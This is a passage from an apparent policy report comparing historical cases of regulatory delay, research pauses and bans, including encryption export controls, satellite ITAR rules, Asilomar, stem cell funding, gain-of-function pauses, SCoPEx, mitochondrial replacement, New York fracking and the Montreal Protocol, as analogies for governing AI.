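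US export controls on encryption also left a security flaw behind. Engineers had designed web security so that two machines could agree on a weak "export-grade" method, which allowed American and foreign computers to communicate. Many servers still accepted these methods long after the law stopped requiring them. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website altered the opening messages so that the website offered an export-grade key, which some browsers accepted by mistake. The attacker could then break that key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power and read or change the traffic. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's website. A related attack called Logjam followed in May. Vermeer adds that export-grade encryption contributed to weaknesses found in 2023 in a radio standard that police forces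 use in many countries.

A safety review would not usually cause this kind of damage, because a developer who passes it can then sell the best version. The encryption rules let companies sell sooner if they offered a worse product. Companies did so, and the worse product lasted fifteen years longer than the rule.

### Satellites become munitions

Satellites should have been easier to control than software, because only a few companies can build them and they have to be physically shipped abroad. The United States had licensed commercial satellites as weapons for most of the period since 1976, but in 1996 it moved their licensing to the Commerce Department, which had a lighter procedure. That year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, crashed just after launch.

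Insurers wanted to know why the launch had failed before they would cover another. Engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and its competitor Hughes helped the Chinese investigate, with no US officials present. The government later fined both companies over concern that they had helped China improve its missiles. Members of Congress blamed the lighter licensing, although the disputed information was mainly about the rocket, which the satellite licence did not cover. In 1998 Congress ordered the State Department to take satellites back under its arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

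In an Air Force survey published in 2007, 202 American space companies estimated that licence problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. This was 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 percent of its total revenue, since the US government was by far its largest customer. The survey measured lost sales, not months of waiting, so the length of the local delay is not well known.

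### A fall in market share that may not be one

The loss of market share persuaded Congress, but people who cited it disagreed about its size. The Air Force survey reported that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Space Review gives a fall from an average of 83 percent before the change to 50 percent after it, and adds that the export rules played a significant part but were not the only cause.

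Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the usual story, that strict licences caused the fall, is mostly wrong. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale. A satellite launched in 1997 might have been ordered in 1994, when the arms rules still applied. Much of the "before" figure therefore comes from satellites that companies sold under the same strict licences.

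The same lag makes it hard to blame the first losses on lost orders. US satellite exports fell 40 percent between 1998 and 1999, from $1.06 billion to $637 million, too soon for customers to have ordered elsewhere and received their satellites. Slow licences may have held up some deliveries, but worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing also fell that year, from $11.8 billion to under $10 billion, according to Satellite Today (2000), which said it might be impossible to tell how much of the American decline came from the controls. The internet bust then bankrupted several American satellite operators that had been important customers of American manufacturers.

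Hoffner's best evidence is that the American share recovered while the arms rules were still in force. The recovery had begun by 2009, and in 2013 the share reached 69 percent, higher than in 1996–98. It might have risen further without the rules, but it should not have recovered this much if they had driven the industry abroad for good.

Foreign governments had their own reasons to build satellites. Satellite services that only a few governments could once provide were on sale worldwide, and by 1999 commercial revenue was roughly double government and military revenue, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. The United States was bound to lose some of its market share as more countries learned to build satellites.

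### The satellite with no American parts

One group of customers did leave because of the rules. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without American parts so it needed no American licence. Its main attraction was that customers could launch it cheaply on a Chinese rocket. The first one flew from China in April 2005. The Space Review reports that after 1999 no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to the American rules.

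The apparent displacement was small and did not last. By 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, had given up the product. US investigators also found that the company's most profitable ITAR-free model had always contained American parts, which suppliers such as Aeroflex in New York had supplied without getting licences. The company had failed to avoid American components despite a strong commercial reason to do so.

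Few American companies moved either. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, only 23 respondents, about 2 percent, said the rules had led them to move production or research out of the United States. Many more, 336, had avoided exporting products that needed an ITAR licence, and 223 said the rules had encouraged foreigners to offer ITAR-free products.

In November 2014 the government moved communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, as the Defense Department had recommended in what Breaking Defense calls the "1248 report". The ban on selling to China stayed. Customers had gone to Alcatel more to avoid that ban than to avoid slow licensing, so the case is weaker evidence about procedural delay than people usually assume.

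Companies had been running communications satellites since the 1960s, so the controls could not delay the technology's first appearance. Congress wanted them to hold back China. China launched a test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000, but nobody has measured how much further it would have got with American help. Hoffner recommends studying that before changing the rules again.

### What makes work move

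In all these cases a capable rival existed before the delay began. The cases differ in what the rival still needed from the delaying country, and this largely explains what moved.

| Case | Rival at the start | What the rival still needed | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Eli Lilly, already selling | Nothing | Production, until 1998 |
| GM crops | US seed companies, already selling | European customers, for export crops such as wheat | Field trials and BASF's headquarters |
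| Encryption | Companies in dozens of countries | Nothing | Some foreign sales |
| Satellites | Alcatel and others | American components | Mainly sales linked to China |

Work moves abroad most easily when foreign developers need nothing from the country restricting it. People who had read the published mathematics could write encryption software anywhere. Foreign satellite makers, however, needed parts that were hard to find outside the United States, which gave the American government some control over their satellites as well as American ones. US export licences for AI chips depend on the same kind of control.

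A government that controls access to a large market can also slow a technology abroad, because its import rules bind everyone who wants to sell there. European caution about GM wheat affected farmers in North Dakota in this way. An export licence, by contrast, binds only the country's own sellers, so foreign customers are free to buy from someone else. But import rules work only on goods that the rival wants to export, and they would not have stopped a country from growing GM wheat for its own bread.

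Companies seem to move for good only when they stop expecting the delay to end, or stop expecting customers when it does. Hoechst kept its site through 14 years of waiting and then used it. BASF left after winning approval because it saw no market. Most American satellite companies stayed and sold to their own government. A procedure that companies believe will end is less likely to drive them away than an equally long one that looks like a refusal.

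In each of these cases, rivals abroad already had the technology that the government was holding back. Neither Lilly nor the Swiss cryptographers had to catch up with Hoechst or Netscape, respectively. The work moved abroad quickly partly because these rivals had already done the difficult part, whereas a rival that is really behind has to close the gap first.

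## Does paused research recover, and is the time used? Gene splicing, stem cells, pathogens and geoengineering

Research pauses come earlier than crop approvals or export licences, at a stage when nobody knows how useful or dangerous the work will be. Pauses in gene splicing, stem cell research, pathogen research and solar geoengineering show how often the work recovers afterwards and how often anyone uses the time to make it safer.

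### Gene splicing stops for seven months

In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in some animals, to other DNA. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after another scientist, Bob Pollack, warned him of the danger. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, which could combine DNA from any two organisms and let many laboratories do the experiment Berg had abandoned.

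In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied, although the committee couldn't enforce the request. Both had helped to organise the response, so they are not neutral witnesses, but Katja Grace, who studied the episode for MIRI, reached the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

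The pause was meant to last until a conference could assess the risks. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They had little data, and most voted to resume the research under strict rules. In mid-1976 the NIH issued guidelines that everyone it funded had to follow.

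The guidelines sorted experiments by risk and set four levels of physical containment. P1 required little beyond ordinary laboratory practice, while P4 required the equivalent of a military biological warfare laboratory. The guidelines still prohibited a few experiments.

The pause in gene splicing lasted seven months, from Berg's letter to the Asilomar vote. The economist Scott Stern counts two years in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) because he dates the return to work from the NIH guidelines. The field recovered completely. The NIH began to loosen the rules in late 1978, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them.

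Stern describes the pace after the pause as extraordinary, partly because other techniques had improved in the meantime. Teams at Harvard and Cambridge had found much faster ways to sequence DNA, with the Harvard method about ten times faster than before. At MIT, Har Gobind Khorana had built an artificial gene from its chemical parts. Researchers therefore had a small stock of new ideas to use when the pause ended. But the pause did little to cause these advances. Khorana's gene took 24 researchers nine years, so that work had started long before 1974.

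### What the scientists did with the time

Researchers used the pause to write safety rules and to develop weakened strains of E. coli that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. Asilomar also improved everyday practice by forcing chemists and physicists who were new to the field to learn how to handle microbes. They had been moving into it without any such training, and Grace reports that their habits shocked experienced microbiologists.

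Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of gene-splicing experiments without any documented harm to public health. Because the feared harm never appeared, nobody knows whether the precautions would have prevented it. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria, which turned out to be hardier than their designers believed.

Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if the organism causes a stomach ache, but only delays the disaster by a month if the organism would destroy civilisation. The Asilomar rules made accidents less likely, which is enough for the first kind of organism and almost useless against the second.

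She also doubts that the scientists would have continued the pause if the evidence had looked worse but remained uncertain. Many of them badly wanted to resume their experiments, and they hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from stepping in. Congress considered sixteen bills and passed none. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

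Asilomar is nonetheless the best example of officials tightening a procedure early and loosening it as evidence arrived. Berg and Singer contrast it with regulations that stay strict long after the risk is known to be small. They believe the scientists' openness made officials willing to accept rules that could change.

### The race to make human insulin

The guidelines came into force just as three groups began trying to make insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The third was Genentech, a company that Boyer, also at UCSF, had helped to found. People with diabetes then used insulin from pigs and cattle, so human insulin made in bacteria promised a large market.

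Working with the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so the university teams practised on the rat gene. Axel Ullrich at UCSF cloned it in early 1977 using a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. An NIH committee had approved this plasmid, but the NIH had not yet certified it. The team went on using the clones after learning of the mistake, then destroyed them and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. They announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that some people doubted the published account, because the certified plasmid had been available for only three weeks when the team finished the experiment.

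In 1978 Gilbert's team flew to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British government site for research on biological weapons defence. The researchers tried to clone the human insulin gene there, but they got rat insulin again.

Boyer had seen how the rules could disrupt a project and didn't want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he hired two chemists in southern California, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build an insulin gene from scratch. The strict rules existed because natural human or animal DNA might carry something unknown into the bacteria. A synthetic gene would contain nothing unknown, so Genentech avoided the P4 requirement. Riggs later said the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

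Genentech announced on 6 September 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria, according to *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a history of a rival biotechnology drug. The NIH began relaxing its gene-splicing guidelines a few months later.

The guidelines pushed some work to Britain and some to another method. The work in Britain achieved nothing, but the other method won the race. Yi thinks a different group might have won without Asilomar. Another reason for Genentech's success, according to Stern, is that the company would have gone bankrupt if it failed, whereas Gilbert and Rutter also had students to train and other questions to answer. Both explanations are probably right.

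The guidelines delayed insulin itself only briefly, by at most about 16 months on top of any delay from the original pause. If the UCSF team had been free to clone the human gene at the same time as the rat gene, it would have announced the result in May 1977, 16 months before Genentech. But it would still have had to make the bacteria produce insulin, which Genentech had already done when it announced its result. The delay had a benefit, since Genentech's method removed the hazard that the strictest rules were written to contain.

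### Measuring the stem cell shortfall

We cannot observe how gene splicing research would have developed in the 1970s without Asilomar. The American limits on stem cell funding come closer to an experiment, because they did not apply to a similar field that can serve as a comparison.

In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any of the body's 200 or more cell types. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that keep multiplying from one original sample), but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict what universities did with private or state money.

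The rule was looser than earlier policy, because the government had never paid for this research before. But the NIH had invited funding applications in 2000, and scientists had expected to get more. Most of the permitted cell lines had also been grown with mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them poorly suited to treating patients.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, set out to measure how much the limits had reduced American research. They started with 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a list the NIH had published two months before Bush's decision. They then counted the later papers that cited these 16 each year, and noted whether each citing paper's main author worked in the United States. Scientists cite the work they build on, so these citations show where the research continued.

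A falling American share would prove little by itself, because other countries were expanding their research in every field. Furman and colleagues therefore did the same count for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, and scientists were equally excited about both, but no politician had restricted RNA interference. Few laboratories could switch between the two fields.

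To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 100 follow-on papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference. A few years later, both groups still publish 100 a year on RNA interference, but on stem cells the Americans publish 60 and the foreign scientists 100. The American shortfall in stem cells is 40 percent. If the American share had fallen equally in both fields, the shortfall would be zero.

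The real shortfall was 35 to 40 percent overall, and most of it came early.

| Years | Shortfall in American follow-on papers |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51 percent |
| 2002–03 | 59 percent |
| 2004–07 | 29 percent |

By 2007 the research had recovered enough that the gap was no longer statistically detectable, although the funding limits stayed in place until President Obama lifted them in March 2009.

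The August decision can't have caused much of the drop in 2001, because papers in this field take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues blame the uncertainty before the decision. The 2000 election was disputed for weeks, and the new administration then froze the applications the NIH had invited. If they are right, waiting for the decision did almost as much damage as the decision. But something else may already have been making the two fields diverge. The method also compares American research with foreign research, so a surge abroad would look like an American decline.

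### Who recovered and how

After 2003, researchers at the top 25 American universities made up nearly all the ground they had lost, but those at other institutions were still behind in 2007.

Private money explains much of the difference. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research nationwide in 2005. Furman and colleagues think private funding roughly equalled public funding in these years, though nobody kept good records. State governments also promised money, but none handed any out until New Jersey did in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way.

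A scientist who used both federal and private money had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories, with separate equipment. Fred Gage, a leading researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because of the time and resources the separation took. A rich university could afford the duplication, so a second source of money helped here, as it did in the laboratories with late NIH grants.

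Other scientists found partners abroad, where some countries, including Britain, Israel and Singapore, had looser rules. American papers with a foreign co-author fell behind in 2001 but recovered immediately, while papers by Americans alone fell furthest behind. These partnerships moved part of the work out of the country but kept American scientists involved, a milder form of displacement than BASF's departure from Germany.

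The objection to embryonic stem cell research was moral, so there was no safety problem to solve during the delay. A new method that needed no embryos eventually resolved much of the objection. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and a year later teams in Kyoto and Wisconsin did the same with human cells. The American limits may have made such a method more attractive, but they did not apply to Yamanaka's laboratory.

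### Dangerous viruses: three pauses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such experiments could show which natural strains to watch for. Critics feared that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

In January 2012 the leading flu laboratories followed the Asilomar model and agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year because governments needed more than two months to decide what rules they wanted.

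The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked scientists already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the NIH had exempted 10 of them.

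The exemptions show how hard it is to define which research a pause should cover. Half of the exempted projects concerned MERS. The virus does not normally infect mice, so researchers were adapting it to mice to test drugs and vaccines. This made the virus more dangerous to a mammal, which brought the work under the pause.

Officials used the time to commission a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, and to hold public meetings. Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments, but it could not estimate how often accidents would happen because so little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review.

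The pause lasted another 19 months, as long as it had taken to get the advice. In December 2017 the government lifted it and set up a review panel for projects likely to create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The panel approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, so the research resumed. But few projects reached the panel, which had reviewed three by early 2023.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump issued an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House wrote a replacement policy, which it was supposed to do within 120 days. By that summer the NIH had identified more than 40 projects that might be covered, including work on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy, leaving the suspension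 with no end date.

### Did the virus research move abroad?

Unlike stem cell research, this field has no count of follow-on papers, so the evidence comes from individual laboratories, and it is mixed. The 2014 pause reached beyond the United States because the NIH helped to pay for Fouchier's research in Rotterdam. Laboratories elsewhere did not need American money. In 2013, before the pause, a team in Harbin, China, reported making 127 hybrids of bird flu and human flu, some of which spread between guinea pigs.

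Some work abroad continued with American money. The NIH was funding research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation. In 2016 the NIH decided that plans to build hybrid viruses fell outside the pause because it did not expect the viruses to be more dangerous to people, so the work did not have to move.

Scientists can also get around a funding pause without leaving the country if they have private money. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined the original covid virus with part of the Omicron variant. When the NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment, the university replied that it had paid for the work itself. Private funding helped stem cell researchers get around a moral objection, but it defeats the purpose of a pause on work with viruses that might cause a pandemic.

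### The balloon that never flew

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space, for example with fine particles in the stratosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Scientists long avoided the subject, partly because they feared that a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in about two years. Nearly all of this work was theoretical or done in computer models.

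In 2017 Harvard scientists announced an outdoor experiment called SCoPEx, which they hoped to begin in 2018. A balloon would rise to about 20 kilometres and release up to two kilograms of a mineral such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. It would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles behaved. Two kilograms is too little to affect the climate.

No law required a licence, but Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019, and the team agreed not to fly without its review. The first flight, planned for Sweden in June 2021, would have tested the balloon and its instruments without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them. They also opposed the technology as a whole. At the end of March 2021 the committee advised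 Harvard to postpone the flight until it had held a public discussion in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. The balloon never flew, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the experiment was over.

AI Impacts argues that opponents of such tests reason in a circle, because they say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe and then oppose even the small experiments that could provide evidence. This criticism is fair, but SCoPEx could have answered only a small part of the question. Releasing two kilograms of dust can show how particles clump together, but not what a million tonnes would do to the monsoon or who would decide how much to cool the planet.

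Less careful people did go ahead. In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, released two balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Mexico. He had no permission and no instruments to check whether they reached the stratosphere. Mexico announced it would prohibit such experiments, and the company continued in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to pay for its launches. Stardust, a more serious company founded by Israeli scientists in 2023, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, which it hopes to sell to governments.

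Harvard had promised to publish its results and submit to review, so its withdrawal left more of the outdoor work to people who had promised less. Belrose predicted the same pattern for AI. But Harvard's restraint does not fully explain why these companies exist. Make Sunsets needed only weather balloons and publicity, and Stardust's founders had not been part of SCoPEx. Public research also continued, and in 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million to studying ways of cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

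### Why some pauses end well

| Research | Length of the interruption | Did the research recover? | What people did with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | 7 months, or about 2 years until the US guidelines | Yes, completely | Wrote safety rules, weakened the bacteria, trained newcomers |
| Stem cells | 7½ years of limited funding | Yes, by 2007, mainly at rich universities | Found other money and foreign partners |
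| Pathogens | 1 year, then 3 years and 2 months, then a new stop in 2025 | Partly, with repeated interruptions | Studied the risks and set up a review panel that saw few projects |
| SCoPEx | 7 years, then cancelled | No, though others began outdoor work | Reviewed and debated one small experiment |

The length of a pause does not explain its result. Stem cell research recovered during a restriction twice as long as the 2014 pathogen pause, because scientists could pay for it in other ways. The geoengineering experiment SCoPEx had private donors from the beginning and still failed. A review can end only if the developer can meet the objection, and SCoPEx could not, because its opponents were worried about where the research might lead. Evidence about the two kilograms of chalk in the experiment could not settle that.

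The scientists at Asilomar made the best use of their time. They wanted to resume their experiments and could do so only by agreeing on rules that the NIH would accept. The virus researchers wanted to resume just as much, but after 2014 they had to wait for officials who lost nothing by taking another year. If the danger had been real, the eagerness that made the Asilomar scientists work quickly might also have led them to misjudge it.

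Recovery may also be easier in a small field. Furman and colleagues caution that private donors were able to replace federal money for stem cells partly because the sums were modest. Harvard's donors gave about twice as much as the government spent on the whole field in a year. If a field that depends on billions of dollars lost its main source of money, far fewer donors could replace it.

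## How does delay compare with a ban on the same technology?

In 2015 Britain set up a licensing procedure for mitochondrial replacement, a fertility treatment, while the US Congress stopped the American regulator from considering it. This is one of the few cases where a procedure can be compared directly with a prohibition, the tool MIRI prefers for superintelligence. New York's handling of shale gas is another, because the state delayed drilling for six years and then banned it.

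Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a little DNA of their own that children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA cause disease in about 1 in 5,000 births, and some of these diseases kill in early childhood. In mitochondrial replacement, an embryologist moves the nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes, from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and no nuclear DNA. A girl born this way would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the change is heritable.

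### Britain approves one patient at a time

The House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 in February 2015 to allow mitochondrial donation, but only for women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease. A clinic needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, Britain's fertility regulator, and then a separate approval for each patient. Newcastle Fertility Centre received the first licence in March 2017.

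The Newcastle team published its results in July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop et al., 2025) follows the women through the programme, and *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely et al., 2025) describes the treatment. BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* clarifies how many women reached the later stages.

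| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Referred to the programme | 196 |
| Approved by the HFEA | 32 |
| Began treatment | 25 |
| Had their nuclear DNA moved to a donor's egg | 19 |
| Became pregnant | 8 |
| Had given birth | 7 (to eight children) |

The HFEA had approved every application it had ruled on, so refusals did not slow the treatment. Most women left the programme before the application stage. Some chose not to go on, and others could not have IVF for medical reasons. The clinic offered 36 of the women the simpler alternative of testing their embryos and implanting one with few faulty mitochondria.

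News of the first births came in 2023, eight years after the vote. Licensing the clinic took two of those years. The pandemic and ordinary IVF failures account for some of the rest, so it is hard to say how much time the individual approvals added.

The licensing procedure also produced information, because the licence requires the clinic to offer close monitoring of each pregnancy and follow-up of each child. All eight children were healthy at birth, with levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA well below those likely to cause disease. One later developed an irregular heartbeat, which doctors treated successfully. Nobody knows whether the technique caused it, but the team now arranges a heart check for every child at three to six months.

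The public knew less than the regulator did. The HFEA publishes each approval and had granted 35 by 1 July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). But the Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* criticises how little Britain had disclosed about the births before July 2025.

### Congress makes applications disappear

An American clinic that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects. If Congress had merely cut off the money for reviewing these applications, trials might have gone ahead by default.

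Congress avoided this problem in December 2015 with a rider, a short provision attached to a budget law. It bars the FDA from acknowledging any application for research that gives a human embryo a heritable genetic modification. Under Public Law 119-37, the version passed in November 2025, such an application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never begin. The FDA's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* concludes that clinical research on the technique "cannot legally proceed in the United States".

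In 2016 an expert panel found mitochondrial replacement ethically acceptable if doctors used only male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. The FDA could not act on this advice, as *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* points out.

### The first birth

The first child conceived by this method to avoid mitochondrial disease was a boy born on 6 April 2016. His parents, a Jordanian couple, had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, according to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*. They went to John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York. Zhang's team worked on the eggs there, froze the embryo and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, which transferred it to the mother. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) gave this account to correct early reports that the whole treatment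 took place in Mexico.

The American ban did not drive this work abroad, although people often cite the birth as proof that it did. The baby was born in early April, so it was conceived the previous summer, several months before Congress passed the rider. The FDA could still accept applications then, so Zhang was avoiding an ordinary review.

After the birth, Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting to prepare an application. The FDA refused under the ban because the research would create a genetically modified embryo, according to Mitochondrial Disease News' *FDA Warns Fertility Doctor Against Marketing Three-Parent Embryo Process*. Zhang had promised not to use the technique again in the United States without permission, but he kept marketing it, including as a treatment for age-related infertility. The FDA sent him a warning letter in 2017, according to BioNews' *FDA reprimands US doctor trying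 to commercialise MRT*.

Without a regulator's oversight, the case produced little evidence. Zhang's team used an electrical method to fuse the eggs, which other researchers had given up because it produced many abnormal embryos. Three of the four embryos that developed were abnormal. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study explaining technique behind first mitochondrial replacement therapy baby*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge said luck had played a large part. The parents then declined further mitochondrial tests on the boy unless he had a medical need for them, according to Scientific American.

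By 2026, clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine were advertising mitochondrial donation to women who had no mitochondrial disease, according to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*. The clinics claim that younger mitochondria can rejuvenate an older woman's eggs. In a pilot study of 25 women, six children were born, but there was no control group. Liu (2026) reports in *Mitochondrial Replacement Therapy Safety Stirs Controversy*, published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, that prices in Kyiv start at $7,400 and that doctors fear many children have already been born with nobody monitoring them.

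The United States slowed mitochondrial replacement at home more than Britain did. Americans have had no legal use of it in ten years, while eight children had been born through it in Britain by July 2025. Neither country delayed the world's first birth from the technique, and only Britain learned much about the children. But Britain also forbids using the technique for infertility, so some patients may go to foreign clinics because of British law too. The legal scholar Kerry Macintosh expects infertile Americans to travel abroad for it and, in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (2026), urges Congress to lift the rider and let the FDA receive applications for trials.

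### Shale gas on a state border

The Marcellus Shale is a layer of gas-bearing rock under Pennsylvania, New York and neighbouring states. Companies extract the gas by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which means pumping water, sand and chemicals into the rock at high pressure to crack it.

In July 2008 New York's governor, David Paterson, ordered an environmental review before the state would permit large-scale fracking in horizontal wells. The first draft appeared in 2009 and drew about 13,000 public comments. A revised draft in 2011 drew more than 60,000. The environmental department then asked the state's health commissioner for a further review, which took two years. In December 2014 the health department concluded that the risks were too uncertain, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban. New York issued no permits for this kind of well during the more than six years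 of review.

Pennsylvania issued permits throughout. The table gives each state's total gas output in billions of cubic feet, rounded from federal statistics.

| Year | Pennsylvania | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 200 | 50 |
| 2010 | 570 | 36 |
| 2014 | 4,260 | 20 |
| 2019 | 6,900 | 10 |

New York's gas came from older kinds of well, and the state's output fell as those wells ran down. The figures show no change when the review became a ban, because the review had already stopped all the drilling the ban would forbid.

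The gap between the states is larger than the effect of New York's policy. Much of the best rock is in Pennsylvania, and gas prices fell sharply after 2008, so companies would have left some of New York's gas in the ground anyway. But two of Pennsylvania's most productive counties, Bradford and Susquehanna, border New York, so some drilling would probably have spread north without the policy. New Yorkers kept burning gas, much of it from Pennsylvania.

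*The Economic Impact of Shale Gas Development* (Cosgrove, LaFave et al., 2015) used the border between New York and Pennsylvania as a natural experiment, comparing counties in the two states from 2001 to 2013. Drilling raised employment and wages in mining and construction, but manufacturing lost jobs, and the paper found no statistically significant effect on total local employment. Some New Yorkers may have taken jobs across the border, which would make the difference between the states look smaller than it was.

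Researchers disagree on when New York's ban began. Cosgrove and colleagues date a moratorium to 2008, as do Ifft and Yu. Ifft and Yu's *The Impact of Energy Production on Farmland Markets* uses the sudden change in landowners' expectations that year to estimate what future drilling was worth to them. *Hydraulic Fracturing and Economic Outcomes* (Frei and Furchtgott-Roth, 2025), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, dates the ban from 2010, although it also describes Cuomo's decision in 2014. The disagreement is understandable, because drillers could not get a permit in any of those years.

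### A ban that followed the trade

Bans can also push work elsewhere, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 has a clause meant to prevent this. The treaty limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed to reduce CFCs and later to stop making them almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

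A country outside the treaty could have attracted the factories and sold CFCs to everyone else. *Article 4*, the treaty's trade clause, published by the UN Environment Programme, therefore required members to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and, later, to refuse non-members' products containing them, such as refrigerators. Non-members could keep trading with members if they met the same limits and reported their figures.

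The clause put more pressure on non-members as more countries joined. Suppose a non-member sells $100 million of refrigerators abroad each year, and giving up CFCs would cost it $50 million a year. If members buy 20 percent of those refrigerators, staying out costs it $20 million a year in lost sales, which is less than the cost of giving up CFCs. If members buy 90 percent, it loses $90 million, so joining is cheaper.

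Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, found that negotiators later disagreed about the clause's main purpose. Some had mainly wanted to increase membership, while others had wanted to stop industry from migrating and saw the extra members as a side effect.

Every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty by 2009. The trade clause was not the only reason. A fund set up in 1990 also paid developing countries to switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create it. Taiwan is clearer evidence of the clause's effect, because it could not join the treaty or receive the money, yet it cut its use of the chemicals on the treaty's schedule to protect its exports.

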